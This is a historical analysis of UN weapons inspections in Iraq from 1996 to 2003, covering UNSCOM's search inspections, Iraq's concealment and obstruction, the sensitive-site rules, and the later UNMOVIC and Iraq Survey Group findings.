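According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997), UNSCOM wanted to know whether everything Iraq had held back in 1991 had since been disclosed or found, and whether the system that hid it was still working. The second question affected all of UNSCOM's monitoring, because its cameras and resident inspectors, which covered more than 250 sites by late 1996, would be of little use if Iraq could move forbidden work elsewhere.

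Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 was another reason for the searches. An earlier United Nations *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (April 1996) explained that UNSCOM could not complete its material balance without proof that Iraq had destroyed the weapons. UNSCOM had launched search inspections to get round this problem. The report added that Iraq was preventing UNSCOM from clearing it of suspicion by obstructing the searches.

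Iraq had also become less helpful in January and February 1996, after handing over large amounts of data in the autumn of 1995, according to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Al-Sahaf and colleagues, speaking for Iraq, gave the Security Council a different account. They said that Iraq had begun a new phase of cooperation after Kamel left, and that UNSCOM had responded by setting up a "Concealment Section" at its headquarters in June 1996.

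They also said this section believed Iraq was hiding up to 25 working missiles, one or two launchers, chemical and biological warheads, and perhaps an imported nuclear bomb and two more nuclear devices without their cores. This is Iraq's description of an UNSCOM paper, and Iraq had an interest in making it sound far-fetched. UNSCOM was vaguer in public, saying in April 1996 that "relatively minor, but highly significant" quantities were still missing.

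### Provoke and watch

The inspector most closely associated with the new approach was Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines who resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998. His idea was to use an inspection to make Iraq move whatever it was hiding, and to watch it do so:

1. Analysts chose a site belonging to a unit that they suspected of guarding or moving banned items.
2. An aircraft watched the area while the inspectors drove to the gate and demanded entry.
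3. The guards reported the inspectors' arrival and asked for orders, and inspectors with radio scanners recorded what they could of the traffic.
4. If lorries left that site or another one nearby, the aircraft photographed them.
5. Analysts compared the pictures and recordings to work out who had given the orders and where the lorries had gone, which could suggest the next target.

UNSCOM's published accounts of these inspections describe the aircraft and the convoys but do not mention the eavesdropping, which became public through press reports and Ritter's accounts. The Washington Post described it in October 1998 and gave the operation's nickname, "Shake the Tree".

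The U-2 suited the work well because it could stay up for about 12 hours without alerting the guards. UNSCOM explained in January 1999 that it could not send helicopters to photograph a new target beforehand, because Iraq would have seen them and known where the team was going. Once the team was at the gate, helicopters could take turns flying over the site almost indefinitely.

Inspectors using this method could learn something from a delay, which in an ordinary search only helped Iraq. If Iraq held a team at the gate for an hour, inspectors could learn which units reacted and which roads they used, even if the team never got in.

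But the method depended on knowing why the lorries had moved. Suppose the guards would send out a convoy nine times in ten if they were hiding weapons, and six times in ten if they were hiding only ordinary security files. An analyst who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing a convoy leave should then raise the chance of weapons only to 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). The analyst also needs to know how often convoys leave on days without an inspection. Iraq could defeat the method by blocking the gate and keeping its lorries parked.

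### March 1996: five waits in eight days

The first of these inspections lasted from 8 to 17 March 1996. The team had more than 50 members and 16 vehicles, and it visited 14 sites. Iraq kept it waiting at five of them:

| Date | Site | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 March | Ministry of Irrigation | More than 17 hours |
| 11 March | Republican Guard training institute | 12 hours |
| 14 March | Two sites outside Baghdad, at least one belonging to the SRG | About 3 hours each |
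| 15 March | Republican Guard site | 4 hours |

The waiting times come from UNSCOM and most of the site names from Iraq. At nine on a Friday evening the inspectors asked to enter the Irrigation Ministry, and Ekeus telephoned Tariq Aziz repeatedly during the night to negotiate their entry. Tucker rounds the wait there to 18 hours. On 15 March the guards opened the gate only after the inspectors made clear they were ready to call off the search and leave. Iraq probably preferred a late search, which might find nothing, to a refusal that UNSCOM could report to the Council.

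In a statement on 19 March, the Council condemned the delays anyway, calling them clear violations of three resolutions (United Nations, *Security Council Demands 'Immediate, Unconditional, Unrestricted' Access for Special Commission Investigating Iraq*, 1996).

Iraq defended itself in Hamdoon and Aziz (1996), *Letter dated 17 March 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, which Aziz wrote and Nizar Hamdoon, the ambassador, forwarded. Aziz said that the requests had surprised Iraq because 104 teams had worked in the country since the Agriculture Ministry standoff of 1992 without asking to enter anything similar. Two of the requests had come on a Friday, when offices were closed, and officials had to find the staff with the keys. This might explain a delay of an hour or two on a Friday night, but it does not explain a delay of 17 hours, or the 12-hour wait on 11 March, which was a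 Monday.

Aziz was more convincing when he argued that Iraq could not have removed what the team was looking for. The inspectors had said they wanted missiles, missile parts, launchers and large boxes of documents. They had surrounded each building, and helicopters had photographed it before, during and after the search, apart from two gaps of 20 to 30 minutes for refuelling. A crew could hardly have driven a Scud, which is more than 11 metres long, through that cordon unnoticed, but papers were much easier to remove or burn.

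Aziz replied that inspectors could easily tell whether someone had burned documents. Some accounts of the Irrigation Ministry standoff say the inspectors found an incinerator burning when they got in. UNSCOM's account in the United Nations report of April 1996 mentions no incinerator, so the story needs better support before it can count as evidence. Even if it is true, the incinerator may have been burning ordinary waste.

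Aziz wrote that the team had found nothing it was looking for. UNSCOM reported no finds either, but it said the delays had made it harder to judge whether banned items had been at the sites when the team arrived.

### June to August 1996: refusals and concrete pillars

In June, UNSCOM sent a team under Nikita Smidovich to inspect sites belonging mainly to the SRG and the Republican Guard. Iraq refused to let it into four of six sites, according to the United Nations' October *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996). Reuters' *Iraq Agrees to Grant United Nations Arms Experts Immediate Access* gives the number as five. The Council demanded access on 12 June, but Iraq turned the team away again the next day. UNSCOM ended the mission on 15 June.

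On 22 June Ekeus and Aziz signed an agreement on access, but Iraq refused access again in July. Iraqi officials stopped a team on the road on 16 and 18 July, saying its route passed through "presidential areas", and UNSCOM called off the inspection. Aziz then offered to take inspectors to the site himself, and they went on 21 July, five days after their first attempt. The site turned out to belong to the SRG, which used it for transport and communications.

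UNSCOM had seen vehicles moving near there, and Iraq acknowledged that some of the movements could have looked suspicious. It said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars similar in size and shape to Scud missiles. The inspectors asked when the pillars had moved, where they had come from and where they were now.

The inspectors returned to the site in August, and the guards delayed them again. Iraq would not let UNSCOM's helicopter fly over the site to keep watch, and at least two vehicles left before the inspectors got in. UNSCOM also showed Iraqi officials its evidence that convoys had moved while earlier teams waited outside. The officials refused to discuss the convoys or to show the pillars. Amer Rashid, the oil minister, then said that Iraq would allow no more inspections or interviews on these subjects.

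The pillars are the nearest thing in UNSCOM's reports to a decoy, meaning a load that Iraq moved so that inspectors would see it and waste their time. But UNSCOM did not use that word for the pillars or any of the convoys in its published accounts, so a claim that a particular convoy was a decoy needs another source, such as a memoir.

The evidence about the pillars fits several explanations. Iraq may have been moving building materials, or it may have been moving dummy missiles to mislead its enemies, including the inspectors. Or it may have been moving real missiles and invented the pillars afterwards. Showing the pillars would have helped Iraq rule out the last explanation, and if they existed, it would have lost little by doing so. Its refusal is only weak evidence against its story, however, because by August Iraq was refusing to discuss any of the convoys.

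### What the interviews added

In May 1996 UNSCOM also sent a team to question the people who had hidden the papers about how the boxes had ended up at Kamel's chicken farm. Iraq admitted that the organised collection of technical papers, which began in mid-1991, had continued until March 1993. It added that the farm had held only some of the hidden papers, and that someone had burned the rest at another farm a few days before the handover in August 1995.

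The Iraqis said Kamel had controlled all of this himself, with help from his ministry's security staff and later from two SRG officers in his bodyguard. The government had supposedly learned about the boxes from Kamel's girlfriend, one day before it handed them over. When the team tried to ask about the security services, Iraq ended the interviews.

Iraq maintained the girlfriend story for about three months. In July the farm's manager said he had told the SSO about the boxes ten days before the handover. In August Iraq admitted that the story was false and that the government had instructed its representative to tell it so that UNSCOM would stop investigating the security services. Other interviews that month produced clear evidence that SRG officers had also hidden tools and parts from all of Iraq's major missile projects.

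These interviews produced more definite results than the searches of barracks that summer. Inspectors could compare witnesses' accounts, and when they exposed a lie, they learned which subject Iraq was trying to protect. But they depended on Iraq to produce the witnesses, and when UNSCOM asked for 18 people in June 1997, Iraq provided one.

### 1997: burned papers and purged computers

In June 1997 a team inspected sites of the SSO, the SRG and the Mukhabarat, but Iraq refused to let it into three other sites. Iraqi officials travelling in UNSCOM's helicopters interfered with the flights four times, in ways that UNSCOM said endangered the people on board.

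That September, inspectors saw people destroying documents. A joint chemical and biological team was visiting military sites where UNSCOM suspected banned work. On 13 September, vehicles moved inside one site while the inspectors waited outside. An inspector in a helicopter tried to photograph the vehicles, and Iraqis on board manhandled him. When four inspectors got inside, they found signs that someone had moved documents or taken them away. On 15 September, Iraq again failed to stop movement inside a site.

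The clearest case came on 17 September, in central Baghdad. Iraq made the team wait 50 minutes for a senior official to arrive. While they waited, the inspectors filmed people carrying files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a nearby river. UNSCOM concluded that this had invalidated the inspection.

The film proved that Iraq was destroying papers while inspectors waited to read them, and that 50 minutes was enough time to do it. UNSCOM acknowledged that the film did not show what was in the papers. In a reply dated 17 September, the day the inspectors filmed the burning, Aziz said that the first two incidents were small and unintentional, and that he had ordered officials to follow the rules. His orders either came too late or did not reach the people with the files. Hamdoon called the incidents regrettable and blamed "logistical problems".

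UNSCOM's final report, as the Iraq Inquiry summarises it, says that from 1996 to 1998 teams regularly came across "missing files, cleansed rooms, purged computers". The summary does not give places or dates for the computers. A purged computer is harder to interpret than a burning file, because inspectors who film a fire know when it happened and can connect it with their arrival. If they find a computer with its files deleted, they may not be able to tell when they were deleted or whether they had anything to do with weapons.

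UNSCOM also received contradictory statements that it could not resolve. On 29 September 1997 inspectors entered the Mukhabarat's directorate for clandestine operations, which Iraq had barred them from entering in June. Its director told them that it did only research and analysis and had never bought banned goods. UNSCOM had information that contradicted him, but inspectors found little evidence during the visit to prove him wrong.

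### The intelligence bargain

UNSCOM could not have run these inspections without help from governments. They provided the U-2, tips and inspectors on loan, and, according to Ritter and press reports, they also helped intercept and decode Iraqi radio traffic. In return, the governments learned a great deal about Iraq, partly from inspectors who went home after their missions. Tucker notes that team members had instructions not to take orders from any government, but he thought their countries' interests still influenced many of them, if only unconsciously.

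The change of target made this arrangement more dangerous for Iraq. The SSO and the SRG protected Saddam Hussein, so a team that worked out how they communicated, which roads they used and who gave them orders was also learning how to reach him. A team counting fermenters at a vaccine plant learned little that would help anyone attack him. UNSCOM acknowledged the problem to the Council in October 1997, saying that these investigations put it at the "intersection of legitimate security functions in Iraq" and its own main task.

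Iraq had been complaining about spying since 1991. In September 1996 its foreign minister wrote to the Secretary-General that the United States was using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence against Iraq. He relied partly on remarks that the Russian news agency Interfax attributed to an unnamed intelligence official. Ekeus called the allegation baseless and said Russia had denied that the remarks were its official position. The Iraq Inquiry reports that in June 1997 Aziz complained that UNSCOM had begun large inspections on the pretext of claims from the intelligence services of "some States".

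In January 1999, after the inspections had ended, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping for its own purposes. In March the Post went further, reporting that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. The system was good cover because Iraq expected to see UN antennas at its factories.

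Iraq took the reports as confirmation of what it had said all along. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone and said it had accepted intelligence help only for disarmament. The US government acknowledged helping UNSCOM get past Iraq's concealment but denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. UNSCOM could use a recording of guards discussing where to take a box to find the box, and Washington could use the same recording to learn how the guards worked, whatever its original purpose. If the Post was right about the cameras, the Americans had not told UNSCOM about the spying, so Butler could have denied it in good faith. But the cameras would have served a purpose Iraq had never accepted, and Ekeus would have unknowingly given a wrong answer in 1996. The report about the cameras relied heavily on unnamed sources, so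 it is less certain than Ritter's own account of the eavesdropping.

### What UNSCOM found

The investigation did force Iraq to correct its account of 1991. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq admitted in a letter of 3 October 1996 that it had collected and hidden missile production tools and parts in July 1991, and said it had destroyed them in March 1992. It also declared that it had kept three missiles until October 1991, although it had previously said it destroyed all the undeclared missiles in July. In 1997, after some 15 months of denials, it admitted that members of the SRG had guarded banned material and that members of the Mukhabarat had helped to buy it.

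Aerial photographs exposed another false account. Iraq had said that it destroyed its undeclared missile launchers in the summer of 1991, but photographs of the sites from the dates it gave showed no sign of destruction (UNSCOM, 1998). Iraq coached its witnesses to support the summer date until August 1997, when it changed the date to October 1991. The launchers no longer existed, and by September 1997 inspectors had identified the remains of all 14 that Iraq had eventually declared.

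All these discoveries concerned items Iraq had hidden in 1991 and said it had since destroyed. The inspections found no hidden missiles, warheads or stocks of chemical or biological agent. Amer al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam, stressed this to the Council in June 1998. He said that the concealment section had even sent the IAEA, against the agency's better judgement, to look for nuclear material in a church and a monastery near Baghdad.

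UNSCOM meanwhile made more progress on missing missiles by examining scrap. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 of its imported missiles in 1991, and for months it refused to let the remains leave the country. It gave way in February 1997, and laboratories in France, Russia and the United States analysed them. By October UNSCOM had identified engine parts from 83 of the missiles. It could then account for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported:

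| What happened to them | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Used during the Iran–Iraq war | 516 |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 |
| Used in the Gulf War | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 83 |

This made it unlikely that Iraq had a hidden force of 25 imported missiles, which UNSCOM's concealment section may never have believed in anyway. But UNSCOM could not rule out missiles that Iraq had built itself, because it still had no reliable figures for Iraqi-made engines.

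The evidence that Iraq was still hiding something in 1996 and 1997 was strong but circumstantial. Convoys moved while teams waited at gates, officials admitted lying about the security services, and inspectors filmed people burning papers. In its 1998 briefing, published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM conceded that the inspections had been inconclusive, partly because of Iraq's delays, and had come at "a considerable political cost".

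UNSCOM had sounded more confident the previous autumn. The United Nations report of October 1997 states that with full access to sites and people, UNSCOM would be "highly likely" to discover banned items. It treats Iraq's obstruction as support for this view. But fear of American spying could also explain the obstruction, as it could at the Agriculture Ministry in 1992. Investigators after 2003 did find innocent explanations for some of what UNSCOM had seen.

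Under UNSCOM's reasoning, Iraq also could not easily prove its innocence by letting inspectors in. UNSCOM took a refusal as a sign that Iraq was hiding something, but when a team got in and found nothing, UNSCOM could still suspect that the guards had cleared the site in time, as they sometimes had.

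## 1996–1998: special rules for sensitive and presidential sites, and the end of inspections

In June 1996 Iraq turned inspectors away from its security services' buildings. Rolf Ekeus could not force entry, so he went to Baghdad and signed a joint statement with Tariq Aziz on 22 June. Iraq promised immediate access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns". Ekeus also drew up special rules for entering sites that both sides called sensitive. Over the next two and a half years Iraq applied these rules to more buildings and declared others exempt from inspection.

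### The June 1996 rules

Ekeus worked out the rules with Aziz but issued them himself, as instructions to his inspectors. He expected them to apply to very few places. Iraq named five organisations whose sites it considered sensitive: the SSO, the SRG, the Republican Guard, the Mukhabarat and the General Security Service.

An inspection under the rules went as follows:

1. The team arrived without notice, and Iraqi officials declared the site sensitive.
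2. Iraq had to freeze all movement inside.
3. The inspectors waited outside for a senior Iraqi official.
4. Up to four inspectors went in.

The inspectors could not check from outside whether Iraq was obeying the second step. During one 50-minute wait in September 1997, they filmed people burning papers. Four people were also too few to watch every room in a large barracks.

Ekeus agreed to the rules for sensitive sites because he believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply, according to a declassified US Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?* He argued that the rules committed Iraq to allowing inspections anywhere and gave UNSCOM new rights, such as taking samples of documents unrelated to weapons. He later told the Iraq Inquiry that they guaranteed inspections of sensitive sites, including, in his view, the presidential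 palaces, though with some delay. According to the Washington Institute, the United States and other allies complained that the rules were a concession.

In June, Ekeus also got Iraq to accept for the first time that UNSCOM could legitimately investigate concealment, according to the United Nations report of October 1996. But in August, Aziz asked UNSCOM to stop inspections and interviews about concealment, at least temporarily. Ekeus (1996) told the Security Council in *Letter dated 3 September 1996 from the Executive Chairman* that he had refused.

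### From sensitive to presidential

In July 1996 Iraq stopped a team on the road, saying that its route crossed "presidential areas". It stopped three more teams on 27 and 29 September and 1 October 1997, on their way to places it called "Presidential/residential" sites. The chief inspector offered to follow the sensitive-site rules, but Iraq still refused. UNSCOM called off all three inspections because the long delays had made any search pointless. Butler, UNSCOM's chairman since July 1997, told Aziz that he could not accept a class of "sensitive-sensitive" sites that inspectors could never enter.

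In the six months to October 1997, visiting teams inspected more than 170 sites and resident teams made over 700 inspections. Butler acknowledged in the United Nations report that Iraq had not hindered most of these inspections. He also wrote that UNSCOM "must have access to those [sites] which count". The totals show little about access to the security services, because resident teams mostly returned to places already under monitoring.

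Later that autumn Iraq temporarily stopped the inspectors' work and removed some of the equipment they had been monitoring. It later said it had put everything back. By mid-December UNSCOM had confirmed this at the facilities it had visited and found one possible case of misuse, at a chemical plant.

### December 1997: Butler's revision

Butler went to Baghdad in December to renegotiate the rules. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) records how Aziz divided the country:

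| Type of site | Examples | Access Iraq would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Arms factories, army camps, military warehouses | Unrestricted |
| National security | Republican Guard, SRG and intelligence sites | Under the sensitive-site rules, except for the "most secret rooms" |
| Presidential and sovereign | Saddam's offices and residences, ministry headquarters | None, and no flights overhead |
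| Civilian | Private homes | Only if the owner agreed |
| Foreign | Embassies, foreign companies | UNSCOM had to ask the occupants |

Aziz accepted three changes for national security sites. Iraq would shorten delays at gates and at checkpoints on the way. More than four inspectors could enter a large site. The chief inspector and a minder could go in as soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, to make sure nobody was moving or burning anything.

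The right to enter immediately was the most useful change, because an inspector inside the site could see whether Iraq was obeying the freeze. The agreement on team size was weaker, because the chief inspector and a senior Iraqi official had to settle the number on the spot, and Iraq could still delay a search by arguing about it.

Aziz would not discuss any arrangement for presidential sites. Butler asked for a list or a map to show the Council how much Iraq wanted to exclude. Aziz answered that a map would help the United States bomb the sites, and that he would supply one only if the Council's president guaranteed in writing that this would never happen. His fear was reasonable, since the United States had threatened Iraq with force several times. But he said only that the sites were well known and had gates and high walls. Without a map, Iraq could call almost any building presidential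 when a team approached it.

### February 1998: the memorandum on presidential sites

The United States prepared to attack, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad to negotiate. He and the Iraqi government agreed a memorandum of understanding on 23 February 1998. The memorandum reaffirmed the inspectors' right to enter every site, including presidential ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*. But a Special Group that included senior diplomats would inspect the presidential sites, because Iraq objected to the composition and behaviour of UNSCOM's teams.

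The memorandum covered eight compounds. According to *Disarming Iraq* (Phillips, 2002), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, each covered up to 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) and contained up to 700 buildings. These are maximum figures from a critic of the arrangement, and most compounds may have been much smaller. Searching 700 buildings at ten minutes each would take a single search party nearly five days without a break.

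Iraq also received advance notice of the visits. Richard Spertzel, a former UNSCOM inspector whom Phillips quotes, said that with 24 hours' notice any country could hide even "smoking gun" evidence of a biological weapons programme. As with the 15 hours' notice for helicopter flights, papers, cultures and small equipment were easier to hide in that time than a working factory.

In December, Aziz had said that no special arrangement could ever cover these sites. He called the deal a "victory", although it meant that foreign inspectors would now enter them.

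### March–April 1998: the palace visits

UNSCOM wanted to enter the compounds to look for documents and computer data that it believed Iraq had hidden. The inspectors found no banned items, and Iraq had emptied many of the buildings before they came.

UNSCOM thought the empty buildings proved little, because Iraq had known for a month which eight compounds the teams would visit. Iraq had blocked the road to three presidential sites almost six months earlier, so it had plenty of time to remove files and computers. It would probably have removed the president's private papers even if none concerned weapons, so empty offices were to be expected whether or not Iraq had anything banned to hide.

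Inspectors could learn more from the technical tests. Al-Sahaf and colleagues, presenting Iraq's case to Council members that June, said that the teams had sampled soil, air and water, wiped surfaces inside buildings and searched underground with radar. They also said UNSCOM had alleged that the palaces held stocks of VX and anthrax and plants for making biological weapons. Iraq had not yet received the results but expected them to be negative. A plant may leave traces, so negative samples would be real evidence against secret production there, but not evidence about missing documents or sealed containers that had left on a truck.

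### August–November 1998: suspension and return

In June 1998 Butler and the Iraqi government agreed a schedule for resolving the remaining questions. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*, the commission carried out all its tasks under the schedule, but Iraq did not provide the information and documents the commission requested.

In July a team found a document at Iraqi Air Force headquarters. It listed how many "special" (mainly chemical) munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s, figures UNSCOM needed for its material balance. Iraq kept the document in a sealed envelope and refused to hand it over, even after the Security Council asked for it.

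On 5 August Iraq suspended its cooperation with the disarmament inspections and restricted UNSCOM's monitoring. The Council offered Iraq a comprehensive review of its progress in disarming if it resumed full cooperation. The Council's president wrote to Annan about the review on 30 October. The next day Iraq halted all of UNSCOM's work.

Iraq had less reason to please the inspectors than in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods from late 1996, rescued its economy from terminal decline. The Washington Institute reported in 1997 that the United States wanted to keep the oil embargo until Iraq had obeyed every UN resolution, while some other permanent members of the Security Council thought disarmament alone should end it. Iraqi leaders could therefore doubt that full disclosure would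 end the embargo, as Resolution 687 had promised.

UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 11 November. President Clinton ordered missile strikes but called them off when Iraq promised on 14 November to cooperate fully, according to Inter Press Service. The inspectors returned on 17 November.

### November–December 1998: how many inspections Iraq blocked

Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*, sent the Council Butler's report on the following month. The disarmament inspections, which looked for hidden weapons material and documents, covered six places:

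| Place | Did inspectors enter? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taji military facility | Yes | Iraq declared it sensitive but set no conditions |
| SSO cable office | Yes | Iraq declared it sensitive but set no conditions |
| Baath Party headquarters | No | Talks at the site failed |
| Former SSO headquarters | Yes | Iraq had removed all relevant material and would not reveal where it was |
| Apparent private home | Yes | Two inspectors walked through with the residents' permission |
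| Offices of the military industry | Yes | A small team entered; Iraq had prepared the site |

Inspectors entered five of the six places. Iraq had cleared or prepared two of those five, so UNSCOM considered only three of the six visits free of serious trouble.

Butler also reported two failures among the other inspections. On 11 December, Iraqi officials refused to let a chemical team inspect the inside of a monitored site because it was a Friday. A no-notice team did not enter a base of the People's Mojahedin, an armed Iranian opposition group, because Iraq said it had no authority there. The group later agreed in principle to inspections. Inspectors did enter every other undeclared site they visited to look for equipment with both civilian and military uses. Butler wrote that Iraq cooperated with most monitoring inspections, but he gave no overall total, so the percentage of inspections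 that were blocked cannot be calculated from his report.

The dispute over the party headquarters shows how little the two sides had settled. UNSCOM said it had solid evidence of banned material there. Iraq insisted on the 1996 rules, although Aziz had accepted larger teams a year earlier. The ruling party was also not one of the five organisations Iraq had originally named. Iraqi officials demanded a formal letter stating what the inspectors wanted to find, which would have shown Iraq what to remove. Diplomats in Baghdad nevertheless doubted that some of that month's incidents were major infringements, according to Reuters' *UNSCOM Inspectors Resume Full-Scale Operations in Iraq*.

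Iraq's record on documents was worse than its record on access. UNSCOM asked for 12 sets of papers and for access to government archives. Iraq answered one request, with 64 pages that did not appear to contain what UNSCOM wanted. It said the other papers did not exist, could not be found or were irrelevant. Some of these answers may have been true, but the Air Force document certainly existed. Iraq also failed to provide a biological document that UNSCOM had seen in 1995.

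The IAEA was much more positive, reporting that Iraq had given the necessary cooperation. It carried out 28 inspections at familiar sites, made 113 visits to collect environmental samples and joined UNSCOM for 11 inspections at new sites. Both reports could be accurate, because UNSCOM was also asking to enter party and security offices and to read government archives.

### Butler's report and the bombing

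Butler concluded that Iraq had not cooperated fully and that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work. He had cancelled the rest of the planned searches because Iraq was preparing sites in advance. Nobody can know how many of the cancelled searches Iraq would have blocked.

Annan called Butler's account of the month "a mixed picture". He suggested that the Council could conclude that there was no basis for a review yet, give Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway. On 16 December, while the Council was still discussing the report, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. UNSCOM had already withdrawn its inspectors, and it never returned to Iraq.

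Scott Ritter, who had left UNSCOM before the December inspections and took no part in them, called them "a set-up" and said that American officials had pushed UNSCOM to provoke a crisis, according to Dixon's article in the Australian socialist weekly Green Left. The date of the report is weak evidence for his charge, because Butler (1998) had told Iraq in November to expect the report within two or three weeks. That notice does not show who chose the party headquarters as a target, or why.

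### What the compromises gained and lost

Phillips argued that the special rules had gradually weakened the inspections, and that inspectors should have returned only with unconditional access and military backing. The strongest evidence for his view is how Iraq used each concession. Ekeus had intended the 1996 rules for a few security sites, yet by 1998 Iraq was applying them to a political party. After UNSCOM accepted that some sites were sensitive, Iraq claimed that others were too sensitive to enter at all. RFE/RL reported that Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors when they prepared to return in 2002, had the sensitive-site rules dropped.

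But Phillips also cites a panel of former inspectors who believed that only about six of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had surprised Iraq. If they were right, UNSCOM rarely achieved surprise, so the rules cannot have reduced it much. Many of the 260 were routine missions that did not depend on surprise.

Ekeus also had little chance of getting unconditional access in June 1996, because Iraq was refusing entry and the Council condemned this but did not force Iraq to open the sites. His compromise kept inspectors in the country, which allowed them to account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles in 1997. It seems worthwhile for that reason, although he should have insisted from the start that an inspector go in immediately to check the freeze. The 1998 memorandum achieved much less. It got inspectors into the palaces only after Iraq could have removed anything portable, and it postponed the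 American attack by ten months.

The Council was too divided to enforce either arrangement consistently. Some permanent members disliked UNSCOM's confrontational methods and feared they would lead to American military action. Phillips attributed French and Russian reluctance partly to money. Iraq had offered both countries oil deals, and it owed Russia about $8 billion in Soviet-era debt. But a government could also oppose bombing because it thought bombing would end the inspections, which is what happened.

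When the Council voted in December 1999 to replace UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, France, Russia and China abstained. The resolution offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation, but Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002.

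## 2002–2006 and after: what Iraq had been hiding

For almost four years after the bombing of December 1998, nobody searched Iraq for hidden weapons. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA worked there for less than four months. After the invasion, American investigators could go anywhere, question the officials who had run the deception and read their files. They concluded that Iraq had done most of its hiding before 1996 and had little left to hide when the inspections ended.

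### November 2002 to March 2003: UNMOVIC's inspections

Hans Blix now ran UNMOVIC, and his teams gave no notice of their inspections. As head of the IAEA in 1991, he had told his inspectors to name each site a day ahead. UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites by mid-March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. That is about seven a day. Iraq at first objected to reconnaissance flights and reportedly discouraged scientists from talking to inspectors in private, but it gave way on both points by mid-February.

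Blix told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that Iraq had almost always let his teams in promptly, and that he had seen no convincing evidence in any case that the Iraqis knew the inspectors were coming. This does not rule out advance warning, because a team that finds an empty room often cannot tell whether someone emptied it the night before. Still, it contrasts sharply with the view of the former inspectors who thought that only about six of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had surprised Iraq. UNMOVIC had dropped the special rules for sensitive sites, and it employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments for two weeks at a time.

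The inspectors found about a dozen empty rocket warheads, designed for chemical agents, in a bunker at an ammunition depot. They found some 3,000 pages of documents, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers, in a scientist's home. They also established that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision before the war. Iraq had declared the missile, so that discovery did not depend on a surprise inspection. The inspectors found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

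According to the Congressional Research Service, Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, generally described Iraq's cooperation as good on process and lacking on substance. Iraq let inspectors into sites but did not prove what had happened to its old weapons. UNMOVIC sorted the unresolved questions into 29 groups and suggested how Iraq could settle each group. Some questions remained open because Iraq had no convincing evidence for its account, and a few because the evidence contradicted it. Many of the questions concerned weapons Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991, and searching buildings in 2003 could not answer them. The inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began two days later.

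### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

The United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons, first under David Kay, who had chased the calutrons at Fallujah. Kay's *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* (October 2003) described Mukhabarat laboratories and safe houses with equipment that Iraq should have declared to the UN, and reference strains of biological organisms that a scientist had kept at home. But Kay had found no weapons, and in January 2004 he told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong" (quoted in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, 2023). Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy chairman, then led the group through its final report later that year.

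The Iraq Survey Group dated the SRG's hiding of weapons material to 1991–1995, and concluded that Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks left by the mid-1990s. UNSCOM began inspecting the concealment system in March 1996. If these dates are right, the system had largely stopped hiding weapons material just before then. Iraq was still lying in 1996 about how the hiding had worked and who had done it.

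Investigators also had to explain why Iraq went on obstructing inspectors. The group's evidence points to several motives.

The rules that protected Saddam from a coup also made it hard for officers to let inspectors in. Even the commander of the Special Republican Guard could not enter presidential grounds without prior approval, and a Republican Guard commander needed Qusay Hussein's written permission to move any piece of equipment, even for repair. Special Security Organization officers in the units reported anyone who disobeyed. A guard officer who found foreigners at his gate on a Friday night therefore had good reason to keep them there until someone senior took responsibility. This could explain many of the long waits of 1996. It does not by itself explain why people burned files while inspectors waited in September 1997, although a security service might well burn its own secrets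 to keep a foreign team from reading them.

Fear of Iran was another motive. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, every senior Iraqi official regarded Iran as the country's main enemy in the region. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and deterred the coalition from advancing beyond Kuwait in 1991. If Iran thought he still had some, he would get part of that protection without having any. The FBI held 20 formal interviews and five casual conversations with him in 2004, which the National Security Archive (2012) describes as probably among the best evidence of his thinking. In one of the casual conversations, he said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out.

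Officials who had lied earlier also had a reason to keep hiding the past, because a full account would have included their own part in it. UNSCOM (1997) recorded, for example, that Tariq Aziz had accepted responsibility for the decision to deny the biological weapons programme.

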